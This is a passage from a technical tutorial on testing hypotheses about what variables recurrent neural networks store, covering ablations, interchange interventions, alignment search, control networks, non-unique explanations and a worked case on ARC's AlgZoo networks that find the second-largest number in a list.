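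Holding neuron 2 at zero turns the network into a running counter. Neuron 2 therefore matters, but it doesn't store parity, since it is off both before the first 1 and just after it. Holding neuron 1 at zero makes the network output 0 on every string, which is right about half the time. The running counter is almost never right on long strings, so anyone who ranked neurons by lost accuracy would wrongly pick neuron 2 as the better candidate for storing parity. The kind of error is more informative than the lost accuracy, because a count that keeps growing suggests that neuron 2 normally subtracts something.

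Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing immediately, but permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. Making the same change to other neurons provides a useful comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* did this to show that its kick neurons had a specific role.

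### Harmless changes and replacements

We can also use a proposed variable to predict which changes should have no effect. In the parity network, adding c times (2, 1) to the hidden vector changes p = h1 − 2h2 by 2c − 2c = 0. Both neurons respond to the old hidden vector only through p, so the outputs stay the same for any c, even c = 100, which moves (1, 0) to (201, 100).

Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0) after the second input is a much smaller change, but it flips every later answer.

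| Input | Original vector | Original output | Vector after replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) combined both kinds of test on a recurrent network that controls a navigating agent. The network usually took about 250 steps to converge. Starting it with a hidden vector from a run that had already converged reduced this to about 50. Randomising the dimensions the researchers thought important removed this advantage, but randomising the other dimensions did not. Random values might disrupt a network for many reasons, so the contrast between the two sets of dimensions is stronger evidence than the disruption alone.

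Probes can suggest which changes to try. *Under the Hood* (2018) used them to alter the hidden state of an LSTM language model, which strongly improved its predictions of whether a verb should be singular or plural. But when Langdon and Engel pushed a network's activity along a probe's direction, its choices hardly changed.

### The interchange intervention

To test how a recurrent network stores a variable, it is more informative to replace only the part of the hidden vector thought to carry the variable than to replace the whole vector. After a complete replacement with the vector from another run, the network always continues as that run would have, however it stores the variable.

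An interchange intervention uses two runs of the network, a source and a target. We copy the part of the source's hidden vector that is thought to encode the variable into the target's hidden vector, then continue with the target's remaining inputs. If the proposal is right, the outputs should match those of the proposed algorithm when its variable takes the source's value and everything else stays as it was in the target run.

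In the parity network, we can swap p while keeping the component of the vector along (2, 1). The new vector is

h_target + (p_source − p_target)/5 × (1, −2)

We divide by 5 because adding (1, −2) raises p by 5. If the target is at (2, 1) and the source is at (1, 0), the result is (2.2, 0.6), which has p = 1. An input of 1 then leads to (2, 1) with output 0, which is correct when the count was odd.

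The requirement behind this test concerns the order of two operations. Write F for the network's update, v(h) for the value read from the hidden vector, and R for the proposed rule. Then

v(F(h, x)) = R(v(h), x)

Updating the network and then reading the variable must give the same result as reading the variable and then applying its update rule. This must hold for the vectors that interventions create as well as those the network normally visits. Reading the count as odd exactly when neuron 1 equals 1 meets this requirement on visited vectors but fails on (2, 0). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a more general version of the requirement for algorithms with several variables.

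Trained networks rarely meet the requirement exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted outputs. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. The scores below are for the parity network on long random strings and are based only on the output just after each swap.

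| Part copied from the source | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Neuron 2 | 37.5% |
| Neuron 1 | 62.5% |
| p | 100% |
| Whole vector | 100% |

Copying nothing scores 50% because half of all random pairs already have the same parity. Copying neuron 2 scores lower. The last row shows that a perfect score means little if the swap copies the whole state. An algorithm with two variables allows a stricter test, because swapping one must leave the other unchanged.

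### Learning which part to swap

In a network with a hundred neurons, we don't know in advance which combination to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find it.

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables. For many pairs of runs, use the algorithm to work out what the outputs should be after a swap.
2. Multiply both hidden vectors by a rotation Q, which changes the coordinates without changing any distances.
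3. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source to the target.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the network and let the network continue.
5. Adjust Q to bring the outputs closer to the predictions, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
6. After repeating this many times, score the final Q on new pairs.

For the parity network, one correct answer is k = 1 with

Q = (1/√5) × [1, −2; 2, 1]

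where the semicolon separates the rows. The first rotated coordinate is p divided by √5. The second measures movement along (2, 1), which has no effect.

Researchers usually try several values of k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size of the swapped part along with the rotation. Limiting the search to rotations is also a safeguard, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that sufficiently flexible maps can fit any algorithm to a network.

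Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small feedforward network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Swapping learned combinations of neurons, chosen to represent the two equality judgements, scored up to 100%, compared with 73% for swapping the best groups of individual neurons.

Their second experiment shows that a variable's meaning can be unclear even when swapping it scores perfectly. They studied a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. One set of combinations seemed to store whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", and swapping it scored 100%. But a second rotation split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model had stored the words there rather than the relation between them. Similarly,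 a recurrent network that stores its last two inputs separately would pass a swap test for their sum, because swapping both inputs also swaps their sum.

### A count in networks trained to match quantities

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used the method to study how recurrent networks count. Their networks read 1 to 20 item symbols followed by a trigger symbol, then had to produce one response symbol per item, followed by an end symbol. Training never gave the networks a number directly and left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17. For each version of the task, the researchers trained five GRUs and five LSTMs with 128 neurons each, and analysed the networks once they were more than 99% accurate.

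The study compared two algorithms. The up-down algorithm keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response, and it stops when the count reaches zero. The up-up algorithm counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both also store whether the trigger has appeared.

Suppose the target has read three items and given one response, so its up-down count is 2. The source has read two items and given one response, so its count is 1. If the swap works, the target should give one more response instead of two. A swap counted as successful only if every remaining response and the end symbol were correct.

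| Variable swapped | GRU | LSTM | GRU, same symbol | LSTM, same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down count | 95% | 99% | 37% | 96% |
| Up-up count of items | 48% | 54% | 25% | 86% |
| Up-up count of responses | 42% | 54% | 40% | 80% |

The first two columns, for a task with three kinds of item symbol and a different response symbol, clearly favour the up-down algorithm. The last two are for a task in which items and responses share one symbol. All the networks solved that task too, but neither algorithm describes how the GRUs did it. In one of these GRUs, the hidden vector moved along a line as it read the items, jumped back when the trigger appeared, and then moved in the same direction again at a speed that depended on the quantity. A third algorithm, written to match this movement, scored only 58%.

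The researchers also let the search stretch and skew the hidden space, not only rotate it. The GRUs on the shared-symbol task then scored 99% for the up-down count, but also 97% and 98% for the two up-up counts. The up-down count equals items minus responses, so a flexible linear map can convert between the algorithms. The researchers therefore conclude only that they can recover an up-down count from these GRUs and use it to control them, not that the GRUs store that count separately.

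Traces of single neurons were misleading. In a 20-neuron LSTM, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both scored only 40%, and the errors had no consistent pattern such as being off by one. Even in the networks that fitted the up-down algorithm well, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the stored count is not quite the exact whole number that the algorithm uses. The training data may explain some of this, since it contained more small counts than large ones for both the networks and the alignment search.

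### Sequences stored by magnitude

A linear swap fails if a network doesn't store its variables in separate directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this in GRUs trained to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The GRUs had between 48 and 1,024 neurons, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

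The researchers first looked for a separate set of directions for the symbol at each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Both searches failed on the smallest networks. They then noticed that as these networks read, the gates controlling how much new input enters the hidden vector closed gradually and together. This suggested that the networks stored every symbol in the same space but stored later ones at smaller magnitudes.

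Their simplified model shows how this could work. If E(a) is the vector for symbol a, the sequence a, b, c becomes

h = E(a) + 0.4 E(b) + 0.16 E(c)

The first term is the largest, so the network outputs a. It receives a as its next input and subtracts E(a), leaving b as the largest term. Each scale is less than half the one before, so the later symbols together never outweigh the current one. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. A symbol has the same direction at every position, so no direction is specific to one position. To change the second symbol from b to d, one adds 0.4 × (E(d) − E(b)).

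They tested this idea by learning a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, with the GRU's own weights fixed.

| Neurons | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the linear searches had failed only because they work badly on small networks. They trained GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, which prevented the networks from peeling off symbols in the same way. Swapping the directions for pairs scored 95% on these networks with 64 neurons. The magnitude result depended on getting the scales right. When the researchers held constant the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, the score fell to 21%.

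The small networks also show that standard probes can fail to recover information that a network stores and uses. A linear probe recovered only 1% of the sequences from the hidden vectors of the 64-neuron networks, and a more powerful feedforward probe recovered 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%.

Both kinds of intervention work in the largest networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks also close their gates in order, which lets the learned scales imitate the networks' separate directions. A high score doesn't rule out a different account of the same network, so comparing the alternatives is essential.

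### Hidden vectors the network would never reach

Swapping part of one hidden vector for the same part of another can combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of hidden vectors that fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. They also found that three common intervention methods produced vectors unlike the natural ones in language models.

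This can be harmless. The parity network never visits (2.2, 0.6), but we can see from the weights that only p matters, and the network returns to its usual vectors at the next step. A false success is hard to rule out when the weights are unknown. Grant, Han and colleagues constructed a small ReLU network that separates two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to vectors from class B. The network then classified these vectors as A. But in one of the two cases, the neurons that normally signal A stayed off, and the output came from a neuron that no natural input turns on.

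Other errors appear only in some contexts, which for a recurrent network include the inputs that follow. Suppose we change the parity network's vector to (2, 0), which the neuron 1 rule treats as even. If the next input is 0, the vector becomes (2, 1) and every later answer is right, but if the next input is 1, the network gives the wrong answer. An analyst who tried only strings continuing with 0, and ignored the output at the moment of the change, would miss this error.

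Researchers should therefore test many continuations, measure how far the changed vectors are from natural ones, and check whether unusual neurons switch on. Grant, Han and colleagues also trained an alignment to keep each changed vector close to the average of natural vectors with the same variable values. On artificial data, this reduced the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007 while the score stayed above 99%. They caution that smaller mismatches lower the risk of a false success but don't eliminate it.

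### Effects that fade, arrive late or get repaired

An intervention can change a network's output without changing its memory. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) describes networks that produce a repeating wave. In one of them, a push along the output weights caused a very large immediate response, but the output later matched that of the undisturbed network, so the push had not changed anything the network retained.

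*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found a similar split in a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers replaced the model's internal state just before it mentioned one candidate answer with the state from before it mentioned another. In 70% of 397 swaps, the model mentioned the other candidate next, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The state controlled the next mention, though the researchers note that this exploratory test can't rule out an influence on the final answer. This model is a transformer, which, unlike a recurrent network, can also reread its earlier text.

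An intervention can also take effect late. In a delay line that outputs the input from five steps earlier, changing the newest stored value does not affect the output for several steps. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, found a subtler version of this problem in networks that had to recall a number after a delay. With a penalty on large weights, the best network held the number in one direction, which the readout used directly. With a penalty on activity instead, the best networks passed the number through a chain of directions and amplified it along the way. In these networks, the most active directions were not the ones where a push during the delay most affected the answer. Tests should therefore include directions with little activity and continue for as long as the task needs the memory.

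A network with several copies of a variable can repair a change to one of them. Suppose that three neurons all follow the rule

a' = tanh(a + b + c)

where a, b and c are their previous values. With no input, they can all rest at about 0.995 or all at −0.995. If we flip one neuron from 0.995 to −0.995, all three move to 0.76 at the next step and then return towards 0.995. If we flip two, all three end up at −0.995. Someone who changed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

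Hu and colleagues describe the same pattern in mice that had to remember a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the end of the delay. Each half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Recording a proposed variable after changing it therefore helps explain why the change had no lasting effect. If the value stays changed and the outputs are unaffected, this suggests that the network doesn't use the variable. If the value returns to normal, this suggests that another copy restored it.

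## Telling real structure from a coincidental fit

Several variables can fit the same recording perfectly. For example, in a binary string with at most one 1, the parity so far, the running count of 1s, and whether a 1 has appeared yet are all 0 until the 1 arrives and 1 from then on. If the test data contain only such strings, a probe for the wrong variable will score exactly as well as a probe for the right one.

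More varied strings help, but "a 1 has appeared" can still match parity on most of them. Over all eight strings of length 3, the two variables agree on five and differ on 011, 101 and 110. If each symbol in a ten-symbol string has a 5% chance of being a 1, they agree on about 92% of strings, because most strings contain no 1s or just one. A researcher whose parity probe reached 92% accuracy might think the network stored parity slightly imperfectly, when it stored only whether it had seen a 1.

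The same confusion can arise inside the parity network. On strings with at most one 1, its hidden vector is always (0, 0) or (1, 0), so neuron 1 equals the parity, the running count of 1s, and the indicator for whether a 1 has appeared. After the string 11, neuron 1 is 2, which fits only the count. After 110 it is 0, which rules out the count too. Neuron 1 holds the previous parity plus the latest input.

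### Listing rivals and choosing inputs

The first check is to list the candidate variables and find inputs on which their values differ. The table gives the values of six candidates at the end of three strings.

| Candidate | 1 | 11 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running count of ones | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A one has appeared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one 1 so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest symbol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
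| Parity of the last two symbols | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All six agree on the string 1, but 11 and 111 together separate parity from the other five. If the network does not follow parity, we need more strings to find out what it follows. The string 10, for example, separates "a one has appeared" from the latest symbol.

Interventions can be confounded in the same way. Suppose the network has read a single 1, and we change the stored value from 1 to 0. If the next input is 1, parity, the running count and "a one has appeared" should all become 1. They differ only after a second 1 following the change, when parity should be 0, the count 2 and the third variable still 1. Hu and colleagues recommend working out such predictions beforehand, including when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same.

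### Testing far longer sequences

There are always more rival variables to rule out. For example, the parity of the last ten symbols equals the true parity on every string of up to ten symbols, so only longer strings, such as a 1 followed by ten zeros, can distinguish the two.

Longer strings also reveal memories that fade. Suppose a network stores parity as a number that shrinks by 1% at every step while the input is 0, and outputs "odd" when the number is above 0.5. If a 1 sets the number to 1, it is still about 0.90 after ten zeros, and the answer is right. After 69 zeros it is just below 0.5, and the answer is wrong. Test sequences should therefore be far longer than the training sequences and include long stretches of input that should leave the stored value unchanged.

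When the network fails on long strings, its mistakes can still distinguish between competing descriptions of its state. A ten-symbol window predicts an error after ten zeros, and the fading memory predicts one after 69. If the network first fails after 69 zeros, the fading memory is the better description, even though the task required true parity.

### Running the analysis on control networks

A variable may also fit well because almost any network would carry it, or because so many variables were tested that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number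 of tests. Researchers who study recurrent networks can easily make the same mistake. Comparing 100 neurons with 20 candidate variables takes 2,000 tests, and with a false-positive rate of 5%, about 100 would show a match even if no neuron encoded any of the variables.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve the whole problem, because an untrained network really does contain information about its inputs. The paper therefore recommends repeating the analysis on control networks, such as copies of the network with random weights. Suppose that c out of B control networks score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

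p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 control networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099. Each control network should go through the entire analysis. If the researcher searched the trained network for its best-fitting neuron, they should compare that neuron with the best-fitting neuron in each control network.

The paper applied this to probes of language models, using 100 control networks each time. In BERT, a widely studied transformer, probes for whether a film review was favourable beat random guessing at every layer but did not significantly beat the control networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, significantly beat the control networks only at the middle layers.

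In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The R² was about 0.45 using the model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any processing, and about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. Most of the map that a probe finds in this model is therefore in the embeddings, and the trained layers learned only the improvement over the random ones.

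False matches in recurrent networks usually arise because untrained networks often keep a trace of recent inputs. A probe for the latest symbol will therefore do well on untrained control networks, but a probe for parity over 100 symbols should not.

The right control depends on the claim. Shuffling the trained recurrent weights keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, so it tests whether the arrangement matters. Randomly rotating the hidden vectors mixes the neurons without losing information, so it tests a claim that single neurons carry the variable. Rotation is useless for testing a linear probe of the whole vector, which would score the same before and after. Partly trained copies of the network show when the variable appeared during training.

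Even with control networks, researchers still need to look for other variables that could explain the fit. A network trained to report whether a 1 has appeared in its input could score higher than every control network on a probe for parity, only because the two variables are correlated in the test data.

### Limiting the map from activations to variables

A flexible enough map from activations to variables can find almost anything. Take a network with one neuron and no training, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

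h' = (h + x) / 2

After the inputs 1, 1, 0, the network's state is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary. The binary digits list the inputs, latest first, so the parity of the string is the sum of the digits modulo 2. This works on strings of any length. The result also updates correctly, since an input of 1 adds another 1 to the digits and flips the parity, while an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Parity therefore meets both the reading and the updating requirements, although the network only averages its inputs.

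Here the map computes parity rather than the network, and two of the earlier checks would help to show this. A computer stores h to limited precision, about 24 binary digits in the common 32-bit format, so on much longer strings the older inputs are lost to rounding. Applying the same map to control networks with the same rule would give the same perfect score. The most direct solution is to restrict the map. A linear probe for parity has an R² of exactly 0 on this network when we test it on all strings of any fixed length above one.

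Interventions test what the network does with a variable, but they too can succeed by coincidence if the map from activations to variables is unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that each possible output has some activations that produce it. Under these assumptions, a map can make every interchange intervention succeed for any proposed algorithm. It recovers the whole input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and selects activations that make the network produce that output.

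The theorem also assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments, algorithms could be fitted even to networks that could not. Flexible maps reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small feedforward network with random weights. Further experiments used language models that had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. It scored 100% on models with random weights and could also be fitted to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

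Linear maps gave more sensible results on the language models. Their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only after full training. Still, the researchers say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map can miss variables that a network uses, as with Csordás and colleagues' small GRUs, which store a sequence by magnitude. It can also be too flexible. Grant and colleagues' more flexible linear maps fitted three different counts to the same GRUs.

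The safest approach is to choose the form of the map before seeing the scores, then test it on control networks and on symbols not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low, which suggests that its earlier success depended on learning the particular names used to fit it.

### Many explanations of one small network

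Several explanations of the same network can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for a computer to check a huge number of explanations.

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits. Each had, on average, about 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers then started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates, and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

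As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one.

These totals somewhat overstate the problem because they include many closely related explanations, counting the same algorithm on different neurons separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so there are few cases where two explanations could differ. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Researchers can test a recurrent network on many more inputs, since it accepts an unlimited number of sequences.

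None of these three studies used recurrent networks, so their numbers may not carry over. Méloux and colleagues used feedforward networks, Sutter and colleagues used feedforward networks and transformers, and the experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used transformers. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to recurrent networks, because it assumes that the whole input enters at the first layer. But the one-neuron averaging network shows that a recurrent network can have the same problem.

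Part of the explanation of a recurrent network is unique. Whether two hidden vectors are equivalent depends only on the network's behavior, so every correct explanation must treat the same vectors as equivalent. Correct explanations can still differ in how they say the network encodes the differences between states and which intermediate values it calculates.

### Restricting the explanation or accepting several

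*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-uniqueness. Many models may fit the same recordings, in which case the remedy is to restrict the kind of model allowed, for example to linear probes. The network itself may also have several parts that can each do the same job, and the remedy then is to test more interventions.

The paper illustrates the second cause with a tiny network. An input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves the outputs correct. Three explanations therefore reproduce the network's behavior: the output depends only on A, only on B, or on both. The first two are equally simple because A and B are interchangeable, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the explanation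 that only B matters. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving the explanation that both do. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that fit all the results exactly.

Finding the right intervention is harder in a large network, where a backup may become active only in certain contexts. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

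Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Treating two descriptions as equally good is reasonable when we can convert one into the other, as with the different sets of variables for the weight on a spring. It is less reasonable when they predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict every ordinary output of the tiny network, but each is wrong about what happens when we change the neuron it leaves out. We should count two accounts as equally good only after both have passed tests that could have distinguished them.

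### Repeating the analysis on independently trained networks

The last check is to train several networks from different random starting weights and analyse each one. This helps avoid mistaking an accident of one training run for something the task requires. Findings from studies of large groups of networks differ on how common such accidents are.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared thousands of networks on three tasks. The geometry of the hidden vectors (how they are arranged relative to one another) varied considerably with the network's design and activation function. The topology of the fixed points (which ones exist and how activity moves between them) varied far less. The paper's method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, but the vast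 majority of networks for each task met that condition.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety. They began with 10,000 two-neuron networks that had to move from the point (1, 0) to the point (0, 1) in a set time. Some learned a stable fixed point near the target. Others circled past it repeatedly, and some passed through it once before their activity died away. The score depended only on each network's position at the set time, so these differences didn't affect it.

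They then trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 neurons each, on each of three tasks about timing or comparison. In one task, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart, then has to wait the same interval before producing its own pulse. One network starts a countdown from 50 at the first pulse, and the second pulse moves the countdown back to an earlier point. If the second pulse comes too late, this network responds before receiving it. Another network uses separate paths for the two intervals, and the first path is part of a repeating cycle. Both networks are accurate on intervals of 20 to 50 steps, but they store different variables, and unusually long intervals reveal the difference.

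Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a graph by merging hidden vectors that had the same output and the same past and future responses to input. The 400 networks for each task produced only a few different graphs. But the solutions depended on the architecture, since the most common one among GRUs on the timing task did not appear in any of the 400 simple recurrent networks.

They think their results differ from the 2019 findings because of the tasks they chose and because they tested the networks on unexpected inputs. When they examined one of the 2019 tasks, in which a network adds up one of two signals depending on context, the networks differed only in degree.

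Huang and colleagues studied what affects how much separately trained networks differ, a variation they call solution degeneracy. Their networks learned to store bits, compare two stimuli across a delay, generate sine waves or track a position. The researchers compared the networks' behavior on sequences twice as long as those in training, how their activity changed over time, and their recurrent weights.

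| Change | Behavior on longer sequences | Activity over time | Recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| More neurons | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning means that training reshapes a network's internal representations. It makes different networks' activity more alike but their behavior on longer sequences less alike, possibly because the networks fit the training task too closely. Similar activity in training therefore doesn't show that two networks will handle longer sequences the same way. Adding neurons normally weakens feature learning, so the experiments on network size kept the strength of feature learning constant.

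### When every run agrees

Agreement between runs may come from the training method as well as the task. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three memory tasks, using ten random starts at each of four starting weight sizes. On every task, all 40 converged on the usual solution. The networks trained to store three bits, for example, had eight stable fixed points, as Sussillo and Barak's network did.

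The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty for activity that linearly predicts an ordinary network's activity. They ignored the part of the activity that produces the output, because any successful network needs it. If they had instead penalized predicting the new network's activity from the ordinary network's, the new network could have kept the ordinary network's solution and reduced the penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

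The penalised networks also learned the tasks, but they no longer stored memories at stable fixed points. One network stored an angle in a direction that rotated through the hidden space during the delay. Another stored three bits using oscillations, though its outputs were slightly less accurate. In the network that added up one of two signals, a linear probe identified the context less accurately, but a nonlinear probe could still identify it accurately. The penalised networks usually did worse than ordinary ones under training conditions but sometimes did better with much more noise. So the tasks don't require fixed points, even though all the ordinary networks used them.

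Qian and Pehlevan's 2026 study of networks that recall a number after a delay helps explain why ordinary training favours these solutions. In a linear network, training from small starting weights leads to nearly the same one-direction memory as a penalty on large weights. The many-direction memories that minimise activity are more sensitive to noise. If A is the total squared activity produced by a stimulus of size one, S is the sensitivity of the output to noise, and T is the length of the delay, then

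A × S ≥ T²

A network at this limit can halve its activity only by doubling its sensitivity to noise. The exact rule holds only for linear networks, but tanh networks showed a similar trade-off. When a tanh network had to remember +1 or −1 under a strong penalty on weights, it stored the value at one of two stable fixed points. When the penalty on weights was weak enough relative to the penalty on activity, the stable fixed points disappeared and the network used a carefully timed burst of activity instead.

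### What disagreement between runs implies about one network

If two training runs give different variables, both analyses may be right, because a network's state variables depend on its own weights and not on how another network solves the task. The countdown in one of Turner and colleagues' networks is a good explanation of that network if it predicts when a late pulse will cause an early response. The disagreement does rule out the broader claim that the task requires a countdown. Researchers who use trained networks as models of the brain usually want to make claims about the task, so disagreement between runs matters more to them than to someone studying one network.

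Explanations from different training runs may also disagree only in part. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms. Slow rhythms involved many neurons, while fast rhythms depended mostly on a few fast-responding neurons. The neurons behind the slowest rhythm formed a distinct group in every run, but the way a network switched between a given pair of rhythms varied. Some switches changed which neurons were active, some shifted the average activity, and others changed the neurons' relative timing. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description that stays the same across runs, since the overall algorithm may be stable even when different neurons carry it out.

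Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a variable is real. Every untrained network may keep a trace of recent inputs, so the same false match can appear in all of them. A small number of runs can also miss a less common solution. If 14% of training runs produced a different solution, a sample of 20 runs would have about a 5% chance of missing it.

Disagreement between repeated analyses of the same network is more serious, because the weights haven't changed. If two probes or alignment searches with different random starts find different variables, the analyst should check whether one result is a rescaled or recombined version of the other. If it isn't, the data don't yet determine the variable, and the next step is to find an input or intervention for which the two results predict different things.

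## Worked case: networks that locate the second-largest number

The checks so far test one proposed variable at a time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a harder test for its AlgZoo networks by asking whether everything found inside a network explains how accurate the network is. AlgZoo, released in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that locate the second-largest number in a list.

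### The task and the three networks

The network reads a list of numbers one at a time and must then report the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.7, the answer is the third position. The network is a simple ReLU recurrent network without biases, and its hidden vector starts at zero. After the last number, the readout gives each position a score, and the highest-scoring position is the network's answer. ARC wanted to explain the accuracy of three of these networks on lists of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

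| Neurons | Numbers in list | Recurrent, input and readout weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4, 2, 4 | 10 | About 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 16, 4, 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 256, 16, 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

### Two neurons and six regions

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC's analysis of the trained network led it to a hand-built version that is always right:

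h1' = ReLU(−h1 + h2 + x)

h2' = ReLU(h1 − h2 − x)

The score for the first position is h1 − h2, and the score for the second is h2 − h1. The network processes the list 0.3, 1.2 as follows.

| Number read | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The scores are 0.9 and −0.9, so the network picks the first position, which holds 0.3. As in the parity network, the update uses the old hidden vector only through one combination, v = h1 − h2. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, its update is

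v' = x − v

After the network reads the first number, v equals that number. After it reads the second, v equals the second number minus the first, and the sign of v shows which of the two is second-largest. The network needs two neurons to store v because v can be negative and a ReLU neuron's output cannot.

The trained network is less tidy. ARC first rescaled its neurons so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change the outputs. The update then has the form

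h1' = ReLU(−a h1 + b h2 + x)

h2' = ReLU(c h1 − d h2 − x)

where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The signs of the readout weights make Δ = s h2 − r h1, where r and s are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive when the first number is larger and negative when the second is larger.

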